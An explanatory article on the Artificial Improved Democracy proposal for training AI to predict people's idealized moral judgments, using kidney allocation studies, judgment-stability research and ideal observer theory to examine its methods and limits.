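# Artificial Improved Democracy: Training AI to Predict Idealized Human Moral Judgments

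## What the proposal is and how it learns from people's judgments

Artificial improved democracy (AID) is a proposal for using computers to help people make moral decisions. Researchers survey people about the moral questions in some area and train a model to predict their answers, which are called raw judgments. They then correct the model so that it predicts idealized judgments, the answers the same people would give if they were informed, rational and impartial.

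The main test case is deciding who gets donated kidneys. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, begin with a transplant surgeon who learned in the middle of the night that a kidney had become available after a fatal car crash. He had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney, because the chances of a successful transplant were falling. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. A hospital ethics committee works under better conditions, but its members also rarely have time to review all the information, and they may defer to one another or fall into groupthink. Their values can also differ from those of the public that pays for the hospital.

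Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher at Duke University, developed the idea there with the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and others. In undated interviews with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of the project's funders, he said it came from a concern about how far AI was spreading into daily life and from the thought that people are not very good at moral judgment. They overlook things that matter, get confused by complicated cases and have biases they would disown. The name appeared in print in February 2020, when *AI Methods in Bioethics* (Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer 2020) sketched a three-step version and credited the name to the longer, forthcoming paper. That paper came out in December 2021 with seven steps and a fuller account of how to correct the results.

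### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid methods

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reject both of the obvious ways to put morality into a computer. One is a top-down system, which applies general principles to the facts of a case to reach a verdict. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm, so a robot that can save a victim only by injuring the attacker has no permitted option. A computer instructed to minimize suffering in the long run might conclude that it should kill everyone. Simple rules are easier to program, but an absolute ban on lying would forbid lying to an assassin who asks where your friend is hiding. Many ethicists favor more flexible lists of duties, such as autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice in medicine, but these lists use vague terms and give no procedure for settling conflicts between duties. The biggest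 problem, according to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, is that somebody has to choose the principles, and people who hold a different moral theory have no reason to accept the choice.

A bottom-up system learns from cases. In the version Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe, perhaps 1,000 people would each write up perhaps 100 moral problems in their own words and mark which option is wrong, then mark the wrong option in 100 problems written by others. A neural network would train on 90 percent of the scenarios, and the researchers would check its predictions on the rest. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call this "unsupervised" because nobody tells the network which aspects of a case matter, although most machine-learning researchers would call training on people's verdicts supervised. They object that the network needs an enormous amount of data, since any word might turn out to be predictive,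 even "a" and "the". They also object that it can predict that people will condemn an act without revealing why, which is a serious defect when a patient wants to know why someone else got the kidney.

The complaint about data has held up less well than the one about reasons. Schaich Borg's slides, *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, cite Delphi, a 2021 system whose answers to ethical questions human raters found acceptable 92 percent of the time. But a high score still doesn't give the losing patient an explanation.

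AID combines a top-down approach with a bottom-up one. The top-down part is a short list of morally relevant features, which are facts about a case that people think should affect the decision, such as a patient's age or time on the waiting list. AID then learns how much each feature counts from people's verdicts on cases, which is the bottom-up part. The researchers get the list from surveys, so they do not have to pick a moral theory. The list also reduces the data they need and keeps the model easy to understand, because a feature that drives a prediction will often be one that the person would give as a reason.

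### The seven steps

In the general form that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give it, the method runs as follows.

1. Researchers ask lay people or experts to describe the moral problems in an area. In the kidney work the team chose the problem itself: roughly 100,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney, and there were far too few to go round.
2. They ask which features of a case are morally relevant. The kidney surveys also ask which features should have no influence, in order to catch biases that people themselves regard as biases.
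3. They edit the answers, merging duplicates, clearing up vague wording and adding features that ethicists have proposed and respondents may have forgotten. In the kidney project a new group then checks the edited list.
4. They construct scenarios in which the features conflict. Patient A might be 34, with two dependents and a history of three drinks a day, and patient B 46, with one dependent and no history of drinking.
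5. They ask people to judge the conflicts. For kidneys this is a pairwise comparison, a question about which of two patients should get the one available organ. The team's website also lets people flip a coin, which helps to show which differences they consider too small to matter.
6. They extract a model for each individual, showing which features move that person's choices and how the features combine.
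7. They apply the model to new scenarios and improve it where its predictions fail.

Researchers would then correct the models for people's ignorance, confusion and partiality, using experiments on how their answers change when, for instance, they learn more about the case.

The third step, editing the list, requires discretion. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it rests on assumptions and can introduce the researchers' own bias, so they want new participants to check the list. In their early surveys, the vast majority of respondents said that race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. Almost all said that urgency, waiting time, the likelihood of success, age and life expectancy should. They disagreed about whether mental health, criminal records and the number of dependents should matter.

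The researchers think it is safer to infer the weight of each feature from people's choices than to ask for it directly, because people seem better at naming what matters than at reporting how much it matters when features conflict. A feature may not even have a fixed weight. Having five dependent children might count strongly in a patient's favor, but not at all if the patient has a conviction for child abuse. A model that only adds up points would miss this, but modeling every such interaction would require many more comparisons than anyone would complete, so the team proposes to study a few features at a time and ask only the most informative questions.

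For the last two steps, Sinnott-Armstrong told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that a person might answer 30 to 50 comparisons, and the computer would then try to predict their next ten answers. The team had tried something like this at a computer science conference. He said it worked "better than chance but not as well as we would have hoped" and called the program "nowhere near ready for real practice".

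### The name and the aims

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call the method democracy because it rests on surveys of the general public, improved because it corrects common errors to get at what people "really value", and artificial because the result is a computer program. The acronym, AID, refers to the purpose of aiding people in judging. The method is democratic only in a thin sense, because the public supplies the data but none of the seven steps lets it vote on the finished model or reject it.

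The proposal is more modest than its name suggests, because the doctor still makes the decision. Suppose a surgeon has already judged hundreds of conflicts over who should get a kidney, and a model trained on those answers predicts what she would say about a new case if she were free of ignorance, confusion and bias. If the prediction matches her judgment, she has reason to be more confident. If it doesn't, she has reason to stop and think, or to call the ethics committee if there is time. "Artificial Improved Democracy" treats the judgment of an informed, rational and impartial person as evidence about morality that can mislead, so the model isn't meant to define what is right.

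A committee could use the same tool to decide which cases to discuss. In Sinnott-Armstrong's example, ten people have an hour for ten cases. They record their view of each case in advance, find that the model's predictions differ from their views on only two, and spend the hour on those. If they conclude that the model was wrong, they add their verdict to its data. Or they may conclude that they had missed something or had favored a friend of the hospital.

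Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg compare the proposal to GPS, which drivers often trust over their own instincts because they know how easily they get lost. Schaich Borg has since described a "moral GPS" that users train and correct themselves, when they are calm and have time to think. The analogy is limited because a driver finds out at the end of the trip whether the directions were good, while a surgeon who follows the model's advice gets no such check.

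People who rely on a moral adviser might also lose the skill of judging for themselves and fail to notice its mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call these dangers "overblown" but offer no evidence. In her own interview with the foundation, Schaich Borg called the loss of moral practice a real downside. She also saw a large risk that decision-makers would ignore the advice altogether, because it is hard to hear from a machine that a strong conviction conflicts with one's own values.

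### A trial with kidney exchanges

The team's fullest published demonstration of the survey method predates the name "Artificial Improved Democracy". *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used surveys run between the fall of 2016 and the summer of 2017. It dealt with kidney exchanges, in which a patient whose willing donor is incompatible swaps donors with other patients in the same position. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and choosing between them means deciding which patients get a kidney.

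The team started by asking 100 people, recruited through the online labor platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, to propose four attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. Among the attributes that ought to count, age came up 80 times, health-related behavior such as diet and drug use 53 times, and general health 44 times. The team kept only these three; dependents came fourth, with 18 mentions. Age had an advantage because the survey's instructions used it as an example.

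The team then reduced each attribute to two values, which gives eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people judged all 28 pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices. To turn these into scores the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every patient profile *i* has a score *p_i*, and the probability that a respondent chooses *i* over *j* is

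P(i chosen over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The software looks for the scores that best fit all the choices at once. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the researchers could set the top score at 1.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | no major problems | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | no major problems | 0.103 |
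| 70 | 1 drink a month | no major problems | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | no major problems | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

For the top two profiles, the formula gives 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.236), or about 0.81, so the model predicts that roughly four in five respondents would give the kidney to the healthy 30-year-old over the one with cancer in remission. A score reflects how reliably people prefer one patient, and nearly everyone can prefer the same patient even if they think the difference in importance is small. Freedman and colleagues warn against concluding that respondents think saving the first patient is four times as important.

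The researchers also fitted a simpler version, which builds each score from the three attributes alone. Its figures seem to be in the wrong rows of the published table, because they are consistent with one another only when read in the profiles' numerical order. In that order, being 70 instead of 30 multiplies a patient's score by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and the cancer by 0.29, and multiplying these factors together comes fairly close to the scores above. Fixed weights therefore captured most of the pattern in these pooled choices. The simple model did better here than the child-abuse example would suggest, but three yes-or-no attributes can combine in few unexpected ways, and pooling hides people who combine them unusually.

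The adapted algorithm used the scores only to break ties. It first found the largest possible number of transplants, then chose the arrangement with the highest total score among those that reached this number. Freedman and colleagues had never asked anyone to weigh two patients of one kind against three of another, and they thought it inappropriate to let the scores settle such questions.

Even so, the effect was large in 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. The ordinary algorithm matched about 62 percent of patients regardless of profile. The adapted one matched about the same share overall, but it matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. This difference was mainly among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down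 to 0.993, the results barely changed. The effect therefore depended on the order of the profiles, and the simulations give no particular support to the exact scores.

Freedman and colleagues presented this work as a proof of concept and did not advocate using the weights in a real exchange. Their respondents were online workers, who may not represent the public and had no expert advice on, for example, the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. They wrote that a real system would need input from stakeholders such as patients, donors and surgeons. They also concluded that there is no fundamental technical obstacle to building one. Their study supports that conclusion for collecting judgments and feeding them into a matching algorithm. It does not test the "improved" part of AID, because the scores summarize raw judgments. It also produced one set of weights for everybody,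 whereas AID calls for a model of each person. The team has since revisited whether simple models capture how people reason about such cases at all. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty participants for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-making?*

### The account in *Moral AI*

Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer brought the proposal to general readers in *Moral AI: And How We Get There*, published on 8 February 2024 according to the London Review Bookshop. Chapter 6 is about whether AI can incorporate human morality. Judging by the review on Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site on ethics education, the chapter's argument closely follows the 2021 paper, moving from Asimov's laws (p. 165) to the trouble with top-down principles (p. 167), the limits of bottom-up learning (p. 169) and the kidney hybrid (pp. 173–187). It lists more problems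 with bottom-up learning than the paper does, including the possibility that some people find other people's moral views reprehensible.

According to *Sztuczna Inteligencja*, a Polish review (Szczęch 2025), the book uses the name "artificial improved democracy" on page 186 and gives the aim as helping both people and AI make better moral judgments. This is a change of emphasis from the 2021 paper, which describes its goals as helping human decision-makers. Szczęch also reports a procedure for correcting respondents' ignorance by testing what they know about transplants, teaching them what they lack, and surveying them again.

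Group decisions also have a larger place in the book. The publisher's summary of the Korean edition, on Librairie Coréenne's *Moral AI* page, lists the stages as finding the features, measuring their weights, modeling judgments, combining them into a group judgment and then idealizing. It describes two uses. One models what the surgeon would decide in ideal condition, as in the paper. The other models the group that sets a hospital's transplant policy, which includes lawyers, patients and lay people as well as staff. In 2021, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treated aggregation, the combining of many people's judgments into one, mostly as a way to understand why groups differ, and did not include it among their seven steps.

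Ethics Unwrapped recommends the book warmly. Szczęch considers chapter 6 its most important part and is frustrated that the proposal gets only about 15 pages. He objects that people's answers depend on the wording and order of the questions and on how they are taught the missing facts, so another team in another culture might not be able to reproduce the model. He also thinks that calling idealized judgments superior implicitly assumes a single true ethics, whereas in his view giving the kidney to patient A is neither better nor worse than giving it to patient B. The 2021 paper answers this second objection by saying that the standards are the respondent's own. Someone who agrees that a decision should not rest on ignorance or favoritism can call the corrected judgment better without believing in one true ethics. The objection about wording and teaching is harder to answer, because the correction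 itself depends on surveys.

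## Correcting judgments for ignorance, confusion, bias and inconsistency

A model of people's raw judgments reproduces their mistakes, so researchers who want to correct it have to measure how much each kind of mistake changes their judgments. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg list many things that can distort a moral judgment, but propose experiments on four: ignorance, confusion, bias and inconsistency.

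### The four corrections

Ignorance means lacking a fact that matters to the case. To measure its effect, researchers would quiz respondents on what they know, or vary how much information they get (none, some, a moderate amount or a lot) and compare the answers. If people change their answers when they learn more, their earlier answers depended on not knowing. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count the later answer as better only if the new information is relevant and the respondents see it as relevant. They would apply the same idea to cancer patients deciding whether to join an early-phase trial, who often expect far more benefit than they are likely to get. Some might join whatever the odds and others might not, and only research could show which patients would.

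Confusion means having the facts but losing track of them. Researchers would show people pairs of patients who differ in three, six or nine features, or ask them to choose among many patients at once. Suppose a respondent gives a patient's drinking a lot of weight when nine features differ but very little when three do. That is some evidence that the complexity confused her, and the model would then predict what she would say in the simpler case. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that confusion is hard to distinguish from context-dependence, since a feature may rightly count for more when certain other facts are present. Relying on the answers people give with fewer facts also conflicts with the test for ignorance, in which researchers add facts and rely on the answers people give with more. A respondent who changes her mind as the patient profiles grow longer could be better informed,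 more confused, or both.

A judgment is biased if it results from a cognitive bias or from a feature that should not count, such as race, religion or attractiveness. Hiding such a feature from a model may not remove the bias. Postcodes correlate with race and wealth, so a model that uses them can favor white patients without containing any information about race. Researchers could detect this by comparing how often Black and white patients get the kidney when their other features are equal, but they would need to know each patient's race. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that the system as a whole must hold data on forbidden features. It would use the data to detect and correct bias, but not to judge who gets the kidney.

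The condition "other features being equal" requires researchers to choose which features to match. If two patients match on everything the model uses, including postcode, the model will treat them identically whatever their race, and the check will find nothing. Researchers therefore have to match patients only on features that may legitimately count and let the others vary. Postcode should clearly be allowed to vary, but obesity is harder to classify. Several people Keswani and colleagues interviewed thought obesity was relevant because it affects how well a transplant goes, while one wanted to use it cautiously because it can reflect a patient's economic circumstances. If researchers count obesity as legitimate, any racial gap it produces will stay in the model.

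People are inconsistent when they give different answers to the same question on different days, or when only the order or wording has changed. Researchers would repeat each question in several versions, measure how much each version shifts the answers, and predict what people would say if they had seen every version.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also list strong emotion as a distortion, but they propose no experiment for it. They point out that intense emotions will not mislead a computer. However, a model trained on angry people's answers will still reproduce the effects of their anger.

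### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a Bradley-Terry model predicts which of two patients a surgeon will choose. Each difference between the patients adds to or subtracts from the log-odds that she will choose patient A. Log-odds of *L* correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), so zero means an even chance.

Patient A would gain five more years of life than patient B, which counts +0.5. Patient A also drank more heavily, which counts −0.8. The total is −0.3, which gives a 43 percent chance that the surgeon picks A. Researchers find that when people learn how past drinking affects the prognosis, the weight they give drinking shrinks from −0.8 to −0.3. With the new weight, the total is +0.2 and the chance rises to 55 percent, so the corrected model favors patient A instead of patient B.

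This correction assumes that the surgeon would shift as much as other people did on average. But an average shift of 0.5 could come from a group in which half the people moved by 1.0 and half did not move at all. In that case, her corrected chance of choosing A should be 67 percent if she resembles the people who moved and 43 percent if she resembles the others, rather than the 55 percent that the average shift gives.

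People could well divide in this way. In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, some participants asked whether a patient who drank would take care of the new kidney, while others held patients responsible for what they had done. Facts about prognosis address the first concern, but they give someone who is assigning blame no reason to change her answer. Researchers could avoid the assumption by giving the surgeon herself the information and asking her again, but they could not do this for every fact about every feature.

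### The Marshall hypothesis

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take their precedent for predicting informed opinion from the US Supreme Court case *Furman v. Georgia* (1972). In it, Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that Americans knew almost nothing about the death penalty and that, if they were fully informed, they would find it "shocking, unjust and unacceptable". He did not expect information to change the minds of people who support it mainly as retribution. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that research has confirmed his hypothesis, citing one test from 1976, but the evidence as a whole is much more mixed.

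To test this, Vidmar and Sarat (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, interviewed 181 randomly selected adults in Amherst, Massachusetts. Harmon, Falco and Taylor (2022), in *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, report that support for the death penalty fell after people received information, especially about its practical effects, but perhaps not far enough to leave a majority opposed. They call this qualified support for Marshall. A Canadian experiment with 39 student volunteers, described by Vidmar and Dittenhoffer (1981) in *Informed Public Opinion and Death Penalty Attitudes*, supported Marshall more clearly. Opposition among those who received information rose from 33 percent to about 71 percent.

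Other experiments contradict him. Harmon and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which Lord and colleagues gave information to 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty, and both groups became more convinced of their original views. In *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010) gave each of 187 undergraduates information either for or against the death penalty. Students who had opposed it became less opposed, and those who had favored it did not change significantly. This result is awkward for AID because it suggests that informed opinion depends partly on which facts the researchers provide, and a team that taught its respondents about transplants would also have to choose which facts to include.

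A short text may not make anyone fully informed, so several researchers have used semester-long university courses. Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion*, found at least qualified support for all of Marshall's claims. Lee, Bohm and Pazzani (2014), in a paper with the same main title, compared a death penalty class with another criminal justice class. This time, support for the death penalty did not decline with knowledge. In both studies, knowledge did little to change the views of people who supported the penalty as retribution, although another classroom test found such people no more resistant to changing their views than anyone else.

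Harmon and colleagues' study of 122 students found that opposition to the death penalty grew with knowledge. Knowledge about cost and deterrence helped to predict the change, but knowledge about the execution of innocent people did not. In 2001, by contrast, Lambert and Clarke had reported that information about innocence reduced support and information about deterrence did not. Bohm's follow-up work found that opinions changed by a course tended to drift back over time, though a smaller study by Sandys found no such drift after about a year. If a student opposes the death penalty at the end of the course and supports it again some years later, researchers have to decide whether she has forgotten the facts or reconsidered her reaction to them.

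Ignorance may not be the main thing to correct. Ellsworth and Gross (1994), in *Hardening of the Attitudes*, concluded from two decades of research that most people's views on the death penalty, for or against, rest on emotion rather than information. Information may change views on kidney allocation more easily, because few people have held a strong opinion about it for years. But the death penalty studies measured how groups' views changed after they received information, and AID needs to predict how information would change a particular person's views without giving it to her.

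### Asking the same question ten times

The team has studied inconsistency more directly than the other three errors. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairwise comparisons. Six of these were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features in new positions so that people would be less likely to recognize them. The researchers analyzed 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two, excluding those who answered fewer than half the questions. They measured response stability as the share of times a person picked their more frequent choice, so the minimum is 50 percent.

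Stability was about 99 percent on easy cases, where almost everyone favored the same patient, and 86 to 88 percent on the three controversial cases in Study Two. People differed widely, however. On a given controversial case, some never changed their answer and a few split their answers almost evenly. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six repeated cases.

Carelessness does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. In Study Two, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2 percent of the repeated trials. They were not rushing either, since answers that departed from a person's usual choice on the controversial cases took 11 to 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 to 10 seconds for the others. The number of differences between the patients did not explain much. In one of the easy cases the patients differed on five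 features, as they did in all three controversial ones, and people's answers were still 99 percent stable. This suggests that counting features may not be a good way to detect confusion, although the study varied the number too little to settle the matter. People changed their answers more often when the case was close, meaning that their own model gave the two patients similar total scores.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person's different sessions agreed about 80 percent of the time. Models of different people, which were fitted to all of each person's sessions, agreed 73 to 75 percent of the time. The true difference between agreeing with oneself and agreeing with others is probably larger, because one session provides too few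 answers to fit a model precisely, and this noise lowers agreement more between the single-session models. When the researchers ran the same analysis on an imaginary respondent who always followed a fixed rule, the session models agreed only about 88 percent of the time. Real people still fell well short of 88 percent, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change their way of deciding from one session to another.

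A corrected model could predict the answer that a person gives most often, but switching answers may not be an error. Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who is indifferent between two patients can choose different patients on different days without changing her values. Their participants had to pick a patient and could not flip a coin, so we cannot tell from the data whether those who switched were indifferent or wavering. Leaving out the unstable cases would not help, because close calls reveal the most about how a person trades one feature against another. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that nobody should set policy on serious matters using surveys that do not test whether answers change over time. The team's earlier survey for the kidney exchange algorithm asked about each pair only once.

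### Thresholds, shortcuts and second thoughts

To find out why people give such answers, Keswani and colleagues asked their twenty participants to explain their reasoning. Each participant judged three pairs of patients, two of which had received unstable answers in Boerstler and colleagues' study. Ten participants used thresholds or other rules that do not fit a simple weighted sum. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments.

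One participant considered whether a patient had any dependents but ignored how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible for one child or for two and "the suffering is enormous in both situations". In a model that gives each child equal weight, this would look like inattention. Another participant, stuck on a hard case, went with the years of life gained "in a spot of indecisiveness". A survey would record only their choices, and a feature that each person considers relevant would appear to have no effect. It would not show that the first participant had thought the matter through while the second was looking for a way to decide.

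A third participant said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not matter, but then started using them as a sign of quality of life. A researcher who held this person to the earlier statement would treat the new consideration as a bias. Keswani and colleagues think that some inconsistency reflects learning, because people do not yet have stable preferences when the questions begin. In other interviews, which are more favorable to AID, some participants suspected that their experiences as parents made them favor patients with children, and hoped that an AI would be more objective.

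Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, which they revised in 2026, built a model that can represent such rules. It works in two stages. It first converts each feature of a patient into a number of points, using a separate curve for each feature, and then compares the patients' totals:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(Σ h_i(a_i) − Σ h_i(b_i))

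Here *a_i* and *b_i* are the two patients' values on feature *i*, *h_i* is the curve for that feature, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference in points into a probability. In an ordinary linear model every *h_i* is a straight line, so a second child adds as many points as the first. In the two-stage model the curve can jump between zero children and one and then stay flat. The curve for one feature can also change with the value of another.

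Cousins and colleagues tested the model on 55 people from Boerstler and colleagues' studies. It predicted 90 percent of the held-out answers, while a standard linear method predicted 89 to 90 percent. Its advantage is that its curves show researchers patterns that the linear method missed. For one participant, a patient having any dependents counted for almost as much as having two, and extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents.

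Researchers who find a threshold must still decide whether to keep it. The two-stage model also has some standards built in, since it rules out any effect of the order in which patients appear, although order can influence real people. Cousins and colleagues ask whether excluding such deviations aligns an AI with the way people actually decide or with an idealized version of it. They leave the question to future work, but AID needs an answer because applying it requires deciding which departures from the model are mistakes.

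### Checking a prediction that nobody can observe

Researchers can test a model of raw judgments against answers held back from training. They cannot test a model of idealized judgments this way, because nobody has ever judged a case with full information and no confusion, bias or inconsistency. A model could therefore predict 90 percent of a surgeon's actual answers and still be wrong about her idealized judgment in every case where the two differ.

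Researchers could partly check such predictions by predicting how the surgeon would answer after learning about the prognosis, then teaching her and asking. A correct prediction would be good evidence that they can forecast how that information affects her. It would not show that her new answer was better, since one-sided information about the death penalty also changed people's views. Researchers also could not simply add up the effects of four separate corrections, because the corrections may interact. For example, the facts that cure her ignorance may also confuse her.

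Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admitted in 2021 that they had not run all of their proposed experiments. The later kidney studies by Boerstler, Keswani, Cousins and their colleagues measure instability, describe how people reason and improve models of raw judgments. None reports correcting the same people's judgments for all four errors and then comparing the results with a model's predictions.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg again appeal to people's own standards to determine what counts as an error, since people already use these standards to criticize one another. They compare the distinction between raw and corrected judgments to the linguistic distinction between a speaker's performance, which includes slips of the tongue, and her competence in the language. A corrected judgment would express the person's moral competence.

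This works well when the person would disown the influence as soon as someone pointed it out. A surgeon who learns that she has been favoring patients from rich neighborhoods will probably not defend the practice. It works less well for the participant who ignored the number of children, or for someone who changes her answer in the fourth session, because they can agree that confusion is bad and still deny that they were confused. The researchers could ask them which answer they stand by, which would be fairer than deciding for them. But the reply would be another raw judgment that might also depend on the day and the wording of the question.

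## Why idealized judgments might deserve authority

A surgeon who learns that a model of her corrected judgment disagrees with her could reasonably ask why she should care. The answer that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. People already treat ignorance, confusion and bias as faults in a moral judgment.
2. A judgment free of these faults is better evidence of what is right, or at least of what the person values.
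3. An AI can predict what that judgment would be.
4. If the prediction differs from the surgeon's present view, she has a reason to reconsider.

The kidney studies have not yet shown that an AI can make the prediction. But even a perfect prediction would carry no weight with her unless the first two claims were true.

### Faults that people already recognize

The evidence for the first claim is that people criticize one another's moral judgments for these faults. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that people do this even if they doubt that morality is objective or forget to apply the same standards to themselves. An encyclopedia entry, *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, similarly says that it would be peculiar to disapprove of an act while believing you were mistaken about the nonmoral facts.

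Agreement is weaker on the other faults. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count only "excessive" emotion as a distortion, which leaves open how much is too much. A surgeon's pity for a patient who has waited six years may cloud her judgment, or it may help her recognize how long that wait is. Nearly everyone thinks she should not favor her cousin, but many also think a doctor owes more to her own patients than to strangers, and would not call that favoritism.

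Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would settle disputes about whether a judgment is faulty by predicting what each side would say without the faults. This works if the two sides disagree about whether someone was biased, but not if they disagree about what counts as bias, because researchers have to define bias before they can predict what people would say without it.

The appeal to people's own standards also limits what AID can correct. In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) distinguish three ways people might fall short of their own standards: they may act against their judgment, misjudge a case given their values, or hold mistaken values. AID addresses misjudged cases and mostly takes people's existing values as given.

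### Firth's ideal observer

Philosophers have long given special authority to the reactions of a well-placed judge. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell, 2018) traces the idea to Adam Smith and his teacher Francis Hutcheson in the 18th century. AID draws on the best-known modern version, which Roderick Firth set out in his 1952 paper *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. Firth wanted to explain what moral statements mean. In his view, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions.

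*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists the six traits Firth gave the ideal observer. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ask for three, "informed, rational, and impartial", which overlap with much of Firth's list.

| Firth's trait | What it requires | Closest part of AID |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows every nonmoral fact | Informed: knows the relevant facts |
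| Omnipercipient | Can imagine and use all these facts at once | Rational: does not get confused by complicated cases |
| Disinterested | Favors no person or thing merely for being that one | Impartial: has no favorites or prejudices |
| Dispassionate | Is unaffected by emotion | Rational: is free of distorting emotion |
| Consistent | Reacts in the same way to the same case | Rational: gives the same answer whatever the day, order or wording |
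| Otherwise normal | Is like an average human being | Is otherwise the person who took the survey |

Firth's observer has to know everything because, as Giubilini and Savulescu explain, saying which facts are morally relevant would have assumed part of the definition he was looking for. AID needs a workable list of morally relevant features. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg agree that some features are plainly irrelevant. An observer would be arbitrary, for example, if it condemned killing a bald man but approved of killing a similar man with hair. For less obvious features, they rely on surveys. If respondents and researchers all overlooked a feature, AID's "informed" judge would overlook it too.

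To deal with complexity, Firth imagined an observer who could hold all the facts in mind, whereas AID's researchers would estimate how an ordinary person who was not overloaded would judge.

Firth left love and compassion out of his list of the ideal observer's traits because he thought they improve judgment only by adding knowledge and disinterestedness, which the observer already has. Campbell instead makes the observer benevolent, meaning that it cares impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures, and arrives at a form of utilitarianism. The choice of a single trait can therefore largely decide between moral theories. AID is supposed to stay neutral between them, which it can do only if "impartial" means something limited, such as not favoring friends. If it meant giving equal weight to everyone's welfare, the researchers would have built in much of utilitarianism before collecting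 any judgments.

The biggest difference is in the last row of the table. Firth wanted moral statements to mean the same thing whoever made them, so his observer has no connection to the speaker. AID starts from a particular surgeon, and another surgeon's corrected judgment may differ.

### Why idealize?

Some ideal observer theories claim that an act is wrong because an ideal observer would disapprove of it. Kawall (2006) defends a theory of this kind in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*. Others claim that the observer's disapproval is evidence that the act is wrong, much as a good doctor's diagnosis is evidence of a disease but does not cause it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say in a footnote that AID relies only on the claim about evidence.

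This choice gives Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg an answer to the philosopher David Enoch's 2005 paper "Why Idealize?" Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains Enoch's challenge, which starts from a watch. If you want to know the time, you have a good reason to keep your watch's battery charged, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with a dying battery would still be right, and you would not have that reason to charge it. Enoch argues that philosophers who think our responses create facts about value are in this second position. They need some other reason to prefer our idealized responses to our actual ones, and he thinks most of them do not have one. AID's researchers can say that they correct the surgeon's judgment to make it more accurate about something that does not depend on it, just as people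 charge a watch so that it shows the right time.

Enoch also considers the reply that people already give informed responses more authority, which resembles the first step in the argument for AID. He thinks they do so because they believe, perhaps falsely, that good conditions help them detect independent facts about value. This explanation fits AID's claim about evidence, but it does not show that such facts exist or that corrected judgments detect them.

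Correcting a person's moral judgment makes it a more accurate expression of their values, but it makes the judgment better evidence of what is right only if those values were already roughly right. Suppose a surgeon thinks that people who drank heavily deserve less help. She could know all the facts, think clearly and treat all drinkers alike, and still be wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that an ideal observer should know what is morally wrong "if anyone does", but that could be true even if nobody knows.

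Another difficulty is that AID is unlikely to remove every fault from a judgment, and removing only some of them can make the judgment worse. Suppose a surgeon underestimates how well former drinkers do after a transplant, but favors one former drinker because he comes from her home town. The two errors might cancel out. If researchers then corrected only her underestimate, her judgment about him would become worse, because nothing would offset the favoritism.

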